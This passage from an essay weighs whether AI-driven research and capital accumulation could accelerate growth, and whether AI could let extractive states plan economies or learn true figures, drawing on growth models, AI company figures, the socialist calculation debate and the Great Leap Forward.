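Trammell and Korinek use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues that λ/β is about one third. At that ratio, the number of researchers must grow by 3 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1 per cent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technological growth slows towards zero.

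When a country educates more of its talented children, more of them become researchers, so R in the equation rises and technology grows faster for a while. Once everyone with the talent is a researcher, this no longer raises R, and the country ends up richer but not growing any faster.

### When capital supplies the effort

Suppose that machines take over research while people still do all the other work. A country builds machines out of its output, so research effort now grows with output, and output grows with technology. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

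growth of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Better technology now funds more research, which produces better technology. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and fades if it is smaller. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, a ratio that matches the estimate of one third. When technology doubles, the country can afford twice as many research machines, but each further percentage point of progress takes eight times as much effort, so growth falls to a quarter of its previous rate.

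On that estimate, automating research alone would not keep an economy growing, but it would raise growth somewhat if the population was also growing. With population growth of 1 per cent a year, Trammell and Korinek's formulas give long-run technological growth of 0.5 per cent a year with automated research and 0.33 per cent without it.

But the estimates vary widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek calculate that λ/β is about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software, though neither figure allows for help from discoveries in other industries. AI that improved chips and software could therefore speed up its own development even if progress in medicine or construction kept getting harder.

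Growth could be very fast at first even if it eventually fades. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months.

Acceleration becomes easier if machines also do much of the ordinary work. The condition is then

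λ / (1 − α) > β

where α is capital's share of income from production. With λ/β at one third, growth accelerates once α passes two thirds. Trammell and Korinek put the current share at about one third. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, examine the extreme case in which machines do all the research and λ is 1. If β is below 1, technology becomes infinite on a definite date. No real economy could do that, so something the equation omits would have to intervene first.

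### Tasks that stay human

The equation omits the fact that research consists of many tasks. A drug company has to choose a target, design a molecule, make it, test it on patients and persuade a regulator. Doing one of these a million times faster does not remove the need for the others. Aghion and colleagues therefore assume an elasticity of substitution below one between research tasks, as in the Soviet example of lorries without drivers.

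Their model limits what partial automation can achieve. Suppose that machines do a fraction b of the tasks in unlimited quantity and all the researchers move to the rest. If the elasticity is 0.5, effective research effort can rise to at most 1/(1 − b)² times its original level. The limit is four times the original level when half the tasks are automated and a hundred times when nine tenths are, and it disappears only when machines do every task.

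In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones, who also worked on the 2019 paper, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these bottlenecks. He points out that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

Some bottlenecks to growth would remain even if AI could think better than any scientist. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power stations improved only modestly because the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency. Growth did not accelerate over that period. There may also be fewer good ideas left to find, however intelligent the AI is.

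Competition could also slow growth. A company pays for an invention because it expects to sell it for some years before a rival produces something better. If machines shorten those years to almost nothing, the company has little reason to pay. In one of Aghion and colleagues' models, machines do the first stage of each invention and people do the second, and speeding up the machines can slow growth for this reason. A state that funds research directly does not need the profits, so extractive states might gain a new advantage. But officials who fund an invention can also shelve it if it threatens their friends.

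In *The Third Great Transition* (November 2026), the economist Oded Galor proposes a reason why growth might look stable until shortly before it changes. He assumes that AI yields less and less extra capability as it moves ahead of the general level of technology, so the two grow at the same rate and measured productivity growth stays steady. Meanwhile, AI's absolute capability keeps rising until it crosses a threshold and can innovate without people. After that, the economy moves either to a much higher steady growth rate or to growth that accelerates indefinitely.

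If Galor is right, the absence of a productivity boom so far is weak evidence about future growth. But growth would also be steady now if human bottlenecks were going to hold it down for decades. Because productivity figures are consistent with both possibilities, it is more useful to measure directly how much research still needs people.

### Growth from capital alone

If machines did nearly all the work, including building more machines, a country could double its output simply by doubling its capital. Growth would then follow a very simple rule:

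growth = saving rate × productivity of capital − depreciation

Productivity of capital here means yearly output divided by the value of the capital stock. Suppose it is 0.25, so that machines worth 100 produce 25 a year. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year. A state that saves 40 per cent of its output adds 10 in new machines, loses 5 and grows by 5 per cent. A state that saves 20 per cent adds 5, which only replaces the machines that wore out, so it does not grow.

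In models where machines do the research, a higher saving rate permanently raises a country's growth rate, whereas in the older models with scarce workers it makes the country richer without raising long-run growth. This seems to favour governments that can force their citizens to save. China invests about 40 per cent of its output at current prices, and the United States a little over 20.

Waste has the same permanent effect in the other direction. If the first state puts its machines in the wrong places and halves their productivity to 0.125, it produces 12.5, saves 5, stops growing and loses its lead. Saving twice as much as a rival only makes up for having capital half as productive. A loss of that size is plausible, given how little extra coal the Soviet Union got from its heavy investment in mines.

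Bad institutions would therefore lower growth every year, whereas in the older models they lower only the level of income. In an economy that still depends on workers, with capital earning 40 per cent of income, misrule that halves productivity eventually leaves income a little under a third of what it would have been, and income then grows at the normal rate. In the capital-only economy, if a well-run state and a wasteful one start with the same capital and both save 40 per cent of income, the well-run state has about 23 times the other's income after fifty years and about 260 times after a hundred.

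Invention also matters, because better machines raise the productivity of capital. Aghion and colleagues add the rate of that improvement to the right-hand side of the rule. Suppose a free country saves 20 per cent and improves its machines by 3 per cent a year, while an extractive state saves 40 per cent but does not improve its machines. At first the free country grows by 3 per cent a year and the extractive state by 5 per cent, but after about eleven years the free country is growing faster. This advantage would last only if the extractive state could not buy or copy the better machines.

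A country can also invest more or less than it saves. When machines earn high returns, investors will send money wherever they expect to keep the proceeds, so a government they trust can attract foreign savings, while one they fear loses domestic savings. Forcing people to save would partly make up for the capital that left.

The rule is extreme because it assumes that nothing except capital is ever scarce. Critical papers such as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* point out that prominent forecasts of explosive growth draw on it. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other natural resources earn 5 per cent of income and machines account for the rest. In the very long run, saving and waste then affect only the level of income, not its growth rate, as in the older models. But halving productivity would eventually divide income by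 2²⁰, or about a million, and the adjustment would take so many decades that people would experience it as slower growth.

### What machines already do in research

No economy is close to that point, but AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and the company expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than its figures for coding and experiments might suggest.

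*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed at three quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Such uneven performance makes bottlenecks likely.

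Capital already supplies research effort at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. A laboratory without that kind of money would fall behind even if its scientists were equally good.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic relied on its own models' ratings of the work, so the exact figures are less certain than the increase. If the August figure meant that machines could do 26 per cent of research tasks in unlimited quantity, research effort could rise by at most about 80 per cent under the formula above. This calculation is rough, because leading a project differs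 from doing every task in it, but it suggests why such a rapid change inside AI companies has not yet produced a comparable change outside them.

The outside testing organization METR sees the same trend. In its report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

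Progress has been most dramatic in mathematics. A December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Mathematics has few of the bottlenecks that slow other research. A proof needs no laboratory or patients, and a computer can often check it. Mathematics also rarely threatens a ruler or an established firm, so an autocracy could automate it with little political risk. But mathematicians publish their proofs, so the country that hosts the computers gains little over any other. An invention such as a new battery can bring income, but only after somebody has built a factory and found customers.

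This is one reason economists' growth forecasts differ so much from those of AI companies. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) cites three scenarios from Anthropic, with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent a year. The highest rate is well above the 9.5 per cent a year that China averaged between 1978 and 2007, and that scenario also has 12 per cent unemployment. The article objects that such scenarios are based mostly on what AI can produce and seldom account for what people would want to buy.

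Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding. They still consider annual growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable. They argue that technology spreads slowly, most work is physical, and people spend more on whatever stays scarce. Other economists expect less. In a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI raises output by only 4 per cent by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026).

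Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to past automation, which is sensible if AI takes over tasks at roughly the historical pace. The 2026 figures from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest a much faster pace in software research. They provide little evidence about factories, farms and hospitals, which produce most output and where Moll and Imas's reasons for delay fully apply.

### Who is paying for the machines

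Private companies in the United States have so far mobilized more capital for AI than states that control their banks, although such control might be expected to give a state the advantage if capital is what counts. Amazon alone said in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, though some of that would go on warehouses and other equipment unrelated to AI. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a Reuters report in November on the Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing.

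Chinese spending is smaller and mixes public and private money. In 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other public investors put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a third national fund for the chip industry. Alibaba, a private company, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI computing over three years. Together these multi-year commitments equal about half of what Amazon planned to invest in one year. Such announcements do not cover all spending in either country, but the difference is too large for the omissions to explain.

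A free country can evidently direct a large amount of capital to one technology without anyone ordering it. Savers lend because they trust the courts to make borrowers repay, and that trust has so far raised more money for AI than China's control over its banks has.

The money may still be going to the wrong places. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", partly because the same companies lend to, invest in and buy from one another. If the data centres don't earn enough, American investors will have wasted capital much as Soviet planners did. But lenders who lose money usually stop lending, whereas a ministry can keep a failing project going for years. The lenders' withdrawal protects the free country from prolonged waste, but it could also make private investment collapse just before the machines became profitable.

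Computing capacity is a better guide than money, because a dollar buys different amounts of it in different countries. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares single sites, so China's total could be closer to America's if China has spread its chips more widely than America has. Epoch AI found that China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work.

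### Export controls and institutions

Chinese institutions may have little to do with this gap. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although it has changed the terms several times. It might have imposed similar controls on a democratic China that it regarded as a military rival. In the growth rule, a shortage of good chips lowers the productivity of capital exactly as misallocation does, so growth figures alone are not enough to separate the effect of American policy from that of Chinese politics.

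China's record in other industries suggests that the controls matter a great deal. The same state and many of the same banks helped build the world's largest battery and solar industries, for which Chinese firms could buy foreign equipment freely. But China had already been trying for years to match the leading chipmakers before the controls began, without success. This is only weak evidence against its institutions, because almost every democracy has failed to match them too. Even the United States depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, to manufacture its most advanced AI chips.

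A fairer test would look at how well each country uses the chips it has. If Chinese data centres stood idle because local officials had built them to impress Beijing, that would be Soviet-style misallocation, which export controls could not explain. If they ran at full capacity and Chinese companies got more out of each chip than American companies did, a shortage of chips would be the better explanation. The Gulf monarchies, which have money and can buy American chips with Washington's permission, provide another comparison.

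### Using other countries' AI

Most countries will not build the best chips or models. An extractive state could perhaps avoid the need to invent by renting AI from abroad, as such states once bought tractors. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper, offers some support. It estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to income growth in OECD and G20 countries over the next decade, and finds that slow adopters still gain by importing goods that AI has made cheaper.

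The difference between the fastest and slowest gainers from AI is 0.85 points a year. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming democratic adds about 0.7 points a year for a generation. An autocracy that adopted AI very well could therefore offset the whole growth advantage of a democracy that adopted it badly.

Some autocracies have adopted AI widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of working-age people who use AI above 50 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, the two highest figures in the world, and below 10 per cent in many poorer countries. Most of the data come from Windows users, with adjustments for people who use phones or have no computer. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that adoption follows income and the share of white-collar jobs. After accounting for these two factors, it finds that the amount of a country's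 work AI could in theory do explains almost nothing more. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are both rich and have many white-collar jobs, so their political systems may have little to do with their high adoption.

*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, November 2026) takes up the question for poorer countries. Björkegren's essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* distinguishes AI that retrieves information from AI that supplies intelligence. A farmer with a cheap phone can use the first kind to identify a crop disease. The second kind is most valuable where there are many knowledge workers to assist, digital records to analyse and firms able to act on the results. Poor countries have less of all these, so they gain less from each additional unit of intelligence. They would still benefit from drugs and other products that rich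 countries invented with AI.

Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, describes how a poor country might stay poor. Robots in rich countries would make goods more cheaply than its low-paid workers, so it would lose the export income it uses to buy foreign machines. High returns in rich countries would draw capital away from the poor country and raise its borrowing costs. AI for office work would do little for a country like the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where most people farm and the main shortages are of physical things such as roads, food and houses. Low investment would then keep the country's income low, leaving it little to invest in later years.

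Proenca presents this as close to a worst case. Its first step is the least certain, since the poor country might also have access to cheap robots. Aghion and colleagues raise a similar possibility. If machines learn to imitate any new technology almost at once, countries that can afford the machines could copy easily, while the rest would still need people to do it. Catch-up growth would then depend much more on access to capital.

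If the leading country's growth sped up, countries that stayed the same number of years behind would fall further behind in income. In *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, Proenca compares this to cyclists going downhill, who spread out on the road although the time between them stays the same. A country twenty years behind the leader has about two thirds of the leader's income if the leader grows by 2 per cent a year, but less than two fifths if the leader grows by 5 per cent.

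How far behind a country stays depends partly on its institutions. In the model in Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson's *Technology and Economic Development* (2026), firms in poorer countries can adopt foreign techniques quickly, but less so where the country has low absorptive capacity, the ability to put new technology to use. *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, from the World Bank, lists weak institutions among the obstacles to adopting AI, along with poor electricity, connectivity, data, skills and management. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that poor countries need not build the largest models but must adapt AI to their own languages and conditions. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) recommends better governance as a cheaper option than subsidies.

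Development organizations recommended better governance long before AI, and most of the obstacles they list would hinder a poor democracy as much as a poor dictatorship. A village without reliable electricity can't run a data centre, whatever its country's form of government. Many extractive states are poor, so their growth may well fall behind in the coming years for reasons that have little to do with who governs them now. To find the effect of institutions, researchers will need to compare countries that start with similar incomes, power grids and access to chips.

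Renting AI also leaves a ruler dependent on whoever owns it. The supplier can raise the price, and its government can cut off the service, as Washington has done with chips. A ruler who worries about this has a reason to pay for domestic AI even when foreign AI is better and cheaper. In an economy that grows mainly by accumulating capital, that choice would lower growth for as long as it lasted.

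## Whether AI could plan an economy

A state that pays for research and machines still has to decide where to put them. Free countries leave most of these decisions to owners who risk their own money. If AI in a single office could decide as well as those owners do, an extractive ruler could do without them, so their fear of investing would no longer matter.

Few extractive states still try to plan everything, and China's economy grew fastest after the party loosened its control. But economists have argued for a century about whether central planning can work, and their arguments help identify what planners would need from AI.

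### The calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners would have no way to compare costs. A socialist state could let people swap cinema tickets for concert tickets, so consumer goods would still have prices. But if the state owned every mine and factory, nobody would buy or sell coal, steel or machines, so these would have no prices. Planners considering a new railway might know how much iron and labour it needed and how much coal it would save, but they would have no common unit to compare them. Mises accepted that an economy in which nothing changed could do without such calculations.

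The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel, raise it if factories asked for more steel than there was, and lower it if steel piled up. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He admitted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and he wanted shops to go on selling consumer goods at market prices. But he thought planners with computers would handle long-term investment better than markets, because prices reflect current conditions, and a new industry changes those conditions.

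Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the hard part of planning an economy was getting the numbers that go into the equations. A shipper earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A central office works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and so lose the details that the shipper uses. Prices let people coordinate without collecting such details in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of firms use less tin, although hardly any of them know why.

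AI weakens some of these objections much more than others. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the economist Yuri Maltsev recalls a Soviet colleague's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to prepare a fully checked plan for the following year. A computer a million times faster would need about eleven days. Hayek's objection to statistics is also weaker now, because AI can read every delivery note instead of a monthly average.

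But some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Nobody can be sure how many families will pay for a new kind of oven until someone offers it. AI can make better guesses and so reduce failures, but a central office would still have to let people try products it expected to fail, or it would never discover which of those predictions were wrong.

### Two early attempts

Viktor Glushkov, who became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962, spent twenty years promoting OGAS, a national computer network for collecting economic data and managing the Soviet economy. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* dates the project from 1962 and reports that it failed to get the necessary funding in 1970. Ministries and factories installed their own computers, but nobody connected them into a national network. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames unregulated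 competition among self-interested institutions and officials. A ministry that controls its own figures can use them to bargain, and it would lose that advantage on a shared network.

Chile got further with less equipment. In 1971 Salvador Allende's elected socialist government brought in the British consultant Stafford Beer and began Project Cybersyn with him, aiming to manage the economy in near real time. According to the magazine Cabinet (2012), the system used a mainframe computer with custom software and a network of telex machines. In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the historian Eden Medina explains that the designers wanted decentralized management as well as rapid reporting, but never finished the system. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended both the project and the government.

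Neither project ran long enough to show whether a computer could plan an economy. OGAS is the more relevant warning for an extractive state because its opponents were inside the government. An AI planner would also need ministries to hand over their figures, and faster computers would not make them more willing to do so.

### When headquarters should decide

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns Hayek's argument into a model of a firm. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. All three can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They first agree on who will own the cafés, then put in their effort, and finally bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can keep it running if the bargaining fails, so she gets a larger share and has more reason to learn about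 her customers.

Central ownership has a different advantage, because a headquarters that controls both cafés can coordinate them. Let G be the number by which this coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort. Let α be the return she could get from running her café alone, as a share of what she gets when she runs it with headquarters. (This α has nothing to do with capital's share of income.)

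Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that each party receives the average of what it would add if the three joined the business in a random order. A manager joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders, and then adds only what she can achieve alone. In a sixth of them she joins just after headquarters, while the other manager is still missing. In the remaining third she joins last, and it makes no difference who owns the cafés. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if G/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

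G > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination must raise the return on her effort by more than 60 per cent. If she can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. Headquarters always tries harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even when G is somewhat below this threshold.

The condition G > 1 + 3α applies only if headquarters can use what the managers know. Suppose instead that each café is worthless without knowledge that only its manager has. Headquarters and one manager then gain nothing from the other manager's café, even if headquarters owns it, because neither knows how to run it. Owning the cafés no longer gives headquarters a reason to try harder, but the managers still try harder if they own them. Local ownership is then always better, as Hayek would have expected. If AI can extract each manager's knowledge from sales records and recordings of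 her work, the condition applies again.

Headquarters might also have all the information and be unable to deal with it. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process only K of them, the condition becomes

G > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the second bracket is 1.24. A headquarters that can process only five cafés must therefore multiply the return on effort by about 2.5 to justify owning all ten. If AI lets it process all ten, a multiple of 1.24 is enough.

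The higher figure exaggerates the difficulty, because headquarters in the model must own either every café or none. If it could buy only the five it can handle and leave the others to their managers, it would need a multiple of only about 1.24 on those five. Market economies already mix large chains and independent shops in this way. Better AI would let the chains grow, but in the model, putting everything under one office is better only if that office can process nearly everything. The amount to process will also grow, because an economy full of AI will have more products and machines to keep track of.

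Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local because AI has little data on rare situations, signals take time to travel, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

### Evidence from retail chains

Most of their evidence comes from American shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system that told each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, and whether to call in more staff. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock and how much.

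Chains like these have taken over much of the market. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent now. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. This fits their model, but large chains can also negotiate lower prices from suppliers and buy rivals, so better central decisions may explain only part of their growth.

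Planning a retail chain is also much easier than planning a country. Walmart's planners know what a lorry or a hectare of land costs because other firms bid for them. Mises made the same point in 1920 about state-owned firms, which could calculate their costs because private markets surrounded them. If Walmart plans badly, customers and investors can go to a competitor, while a country with a single planner has no other planner to compare it with.

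Central control inside firms could still harm politics in free countries. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that very large firms have more power to lobby, and that people may invest less in education when their knowledge gives them less bargaining power. Inclusive institutions might then weaken even if no government adopts central planning.

### AI in the hands of the manager

The economist Avi Goldfarb points out in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that knowledge can also move the other way. A franchise's headquarters often knows more than its outlets about marketing and supply chains, while much of the local work already follows a written manual. With good AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. He cites an experiment on product innovation in which individuals with AI matched teams without it.

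In the model's terms, Goldfarb expects AI to raise α, the share of her return that a manager can achieve alone. In the ten-café example, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the multiple that headquarters needs from 1.24 to 1.98, even if headquarters can process all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that headquarters' knowledge may spread to the managers, but they expect central control to win wherever coordination matters enough. Neither side measures α or G, so the question remains open.

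Goldfarb's version depends on AI reaching ordinary people, and he gives reasons to expect that it will. By late 2024, 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI. He also describes online platforms such as Shopify, which give small sellers sophisticated tools for payments and logistics but leave the business decisions to them. But a ruler who fears independent business owners could keep the best AI for ministries and state firms, which would hold α down and make central control look efficient. The same technology might spread decisions more widely in free countries and concentrate them in extractive ones, and the model does not predict which would grow faster.

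Goldfarb also doubts that a model of the firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. This seems right, because owners and managers in the model choose the arrangement together to increase the total value, whereas a ruler doesn't need the consent of a country's shopkeepers.

### Rulers who take instead of bargaining

A local owner can lose a lot even when no one breaks a contract. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) describes a wholesaler and a retailer who each hold essential knowledge and split their revenue equally. Each bears the full cost of any extra effort but receives only half the proceeds, so both put in less effort than they should.

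Suppose AI then gives the wholesaler everything the retailer knows about local customers. The wholesaler can specify how much work it wants and pay the retailer just enough to cover her cost. Both work twice as hard and revenue doubles. After subtracting the cost of effort, the total gain rises by a third, from 3/16 to 1/4, but the retailer's part falls from 3/32 to zero.

Central control raises output here because the wholesaler still pays the retailer for her work, which a ruler may not do. Acemoglu made a related objection in a 2023 Project Syndicate column, arguing that concentrated power would be a major danger even if AI could do all the calculations of a market. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation.

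A ruler may also choose central control even when it makes the country poorer. Suppose that local ownership would produce 120 and give the ruler 40, while central ownership would produce 100 and give him 80. An owner bargaining with managers would prefer local ownership, because the extra 20 could make everyone better off. The ruler prefers central ownership unless the managers pay him at least another 40 to leave them alone. They could afford this, because they would keep 40, compared with 20 under central ownership. But he could take the money and seize their property later, so they have little reason to trust him. Better AI could increase this temptation by showing the ruler exactly how much each farm and workshop can give up.

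Acemoglu also doubts that even a very powerful language model could capture the knowledge Hayek had in mind, since Hayek was as interested in how people create information as in how they use it. The danger from power would remain even if Acemoglu were wrong about what AI can learn.

### Prices in a fully automated economy

If machines did all the work, the state would not have to worry about how hard managers worked. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) asks whether such an economy would need competing agents. He starts from a theorem by Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who in the 1930s developed methods for finding the best production plan.

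The theorem treats an economy as a list of production processes, each of which turns certain inputs into certain outputs. The aim is to maximize the total value of the consumer goods produced, measured at the prices people will pay. Goods that consumers never buy, such as steel, have no market price, so the theorem uses "shadow prices" for them. McAllester shows that a plan can't be improved by any small change if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit.

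Suppose a country has 100 tonnes of steel. An oven takes two tonnes and sells for 300, while a heater takes one tonne and sells for 100. If these prices stay fixed and only steel is scarce, the best plan is to make 50 ovens. The shadow price of steel is 150 a tonne. At that price, ovens break even and a heater would lose 50. If engineers design a better heater that sells for 180, it would make a profit of 30, so the planner should change the plan. An AI agent in charge of heaters could discover this by checking their profit, without knowing anything about ovens.

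This answers part of Mises's objection, because planners with a complete list of production methods can calculate prices for steel and machines without private owners, but it doesn't answer Hayek's question of where the list would come from. The theorem shows only that the best central plan and a market in equilibrium can lead to the same production, not that competing agents would do better than one large computer. McAllester notes that the theorem describes an economy at a single moment, with fixed production methods, and that a real system would have to keep measuring prices as technology changed.

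An extractive state could use this method while owning every machine. It could let thousands of AI agents trade with one another at calculated prices, and it would not have to persuade investors that their property was safe. The weakness would be that the ruler could override the calculation, for example by keeping a steelworks open for a friend when the results showed that it should close. The mathematics also works for goals other than satisfying consumers. A ruler who gave the system a list of palaces and tanks to build would get prices that directed steel towards them.

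### A simulated contest between plans and markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies. Each economy has 150 sectors, and the markets have 140 firms. The planner estimates demand with an average error of about 3 per cent, calculates how much every sector must produce, and gives priority to essential goods. Firms in the markets adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. One of the markets has smoother prices and more protection against shortages.

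A scoring rule then combines eleven kinds of harm, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, into a single loss. Across ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the better-protected one. The planner also did better in a further hundred economies, and five searches for conditions in which it would do worse found none.

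Fernández Salguero does not treat this as evidence that planning works better, and he lists several ways the design favours the planner. The program assigned firms to sectors at random and never let new ones enter. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, while the planner could supply every sector. The planner also knew which inputs each sector needed, but the firms did not use this information. The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so it could never lose points for them.

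The ban on new firms matters most for a comparison of institutions. A market where two fifths of the sectors have no producer, and nobody may start a business to fill the gap, looks more like an extractive economy than a free one. The simulation also leaves out the discovery of new products, where Hayek and Acemoglu expect free economies to have their greatest advantage.

In the simulation, the computer solved the production equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, which confirms that the arithmetic of planning has become easy. But the program gave the planner an accurate description of every factory, while a real planner would have to get much of that information from officials and managers with reasons to lie.

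## Whether rulers learn the truth about their economies

Hayek's objection to planning was that much knowledge never reaches a central office. Rulers can also be misled when officials know the right figure but report a false one. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, give an example from China in the late 1950s. Xue Muqiao, who had run the National Bureau of Statistics, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever harvest figures would please their provincial leaders, but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them.

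The dictator's information problem is that frightened or ambitious subordinates tell a ruler what the ruler wants to hear. This slows growth because a ruler who believes false figures puts money and workers in the wrong places. AI could solve this problem for extractive states if it got the facts without going through subordinates.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe (2001) writes that no dictator can be sure how much support he has. Harsher repression makes people more careful to look loyal, so the rulers who most need to know who opposes them have the most trouble finding out. Wintrobe calls this the dictator's dilemma. The chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012) gives the example of the emperor Nero, who entered music contests and could not know whether anyone liked his lyre playing.

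Repression that hides a ruler's true popularity from him does not always endanger him. In the model in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), it also hides his popularity from the opposition, and opponents who can't tell how many people would join them may stay at home. But this does not help the ruler find out how much grain there is.

A shrewd ruler could assume that everyone exaggerates. In a model by the economist Canice Prendergast, cited by Fan and colleagues, a supervisor who does this makes decisions that are right on average, but he still loses some information. During the Great Leap Forward the loss was enormous, because some officials exaggerated far more than others.

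### False harvests in the Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialize China rapidly. Officials gathered farmers into communes, and some 41 million people left farm work within a year. Leaders who had urged caution lost their posts or had to confess their mistakes, while enthusiasts won promotion, so local officials competed to report huge harvests. On 8 June, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By late September, the highest claims were 64 tonnes a hectare for wheat and about 450 for rice.

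All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list overstated their grain output in 1958, including Jilin by 13 per cent, Sichuan by 100 per cent and Shandong by 308 per cent. If Beijing had halved every figure, it would have got Sichuan right but credited Shandong with twice its real harvest and Jilin with little more than half. Beijing actually discounted the reports far too little. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for exaggeration and still promised Mao at least 375 million tonnes, when the harvest was about 200 million.

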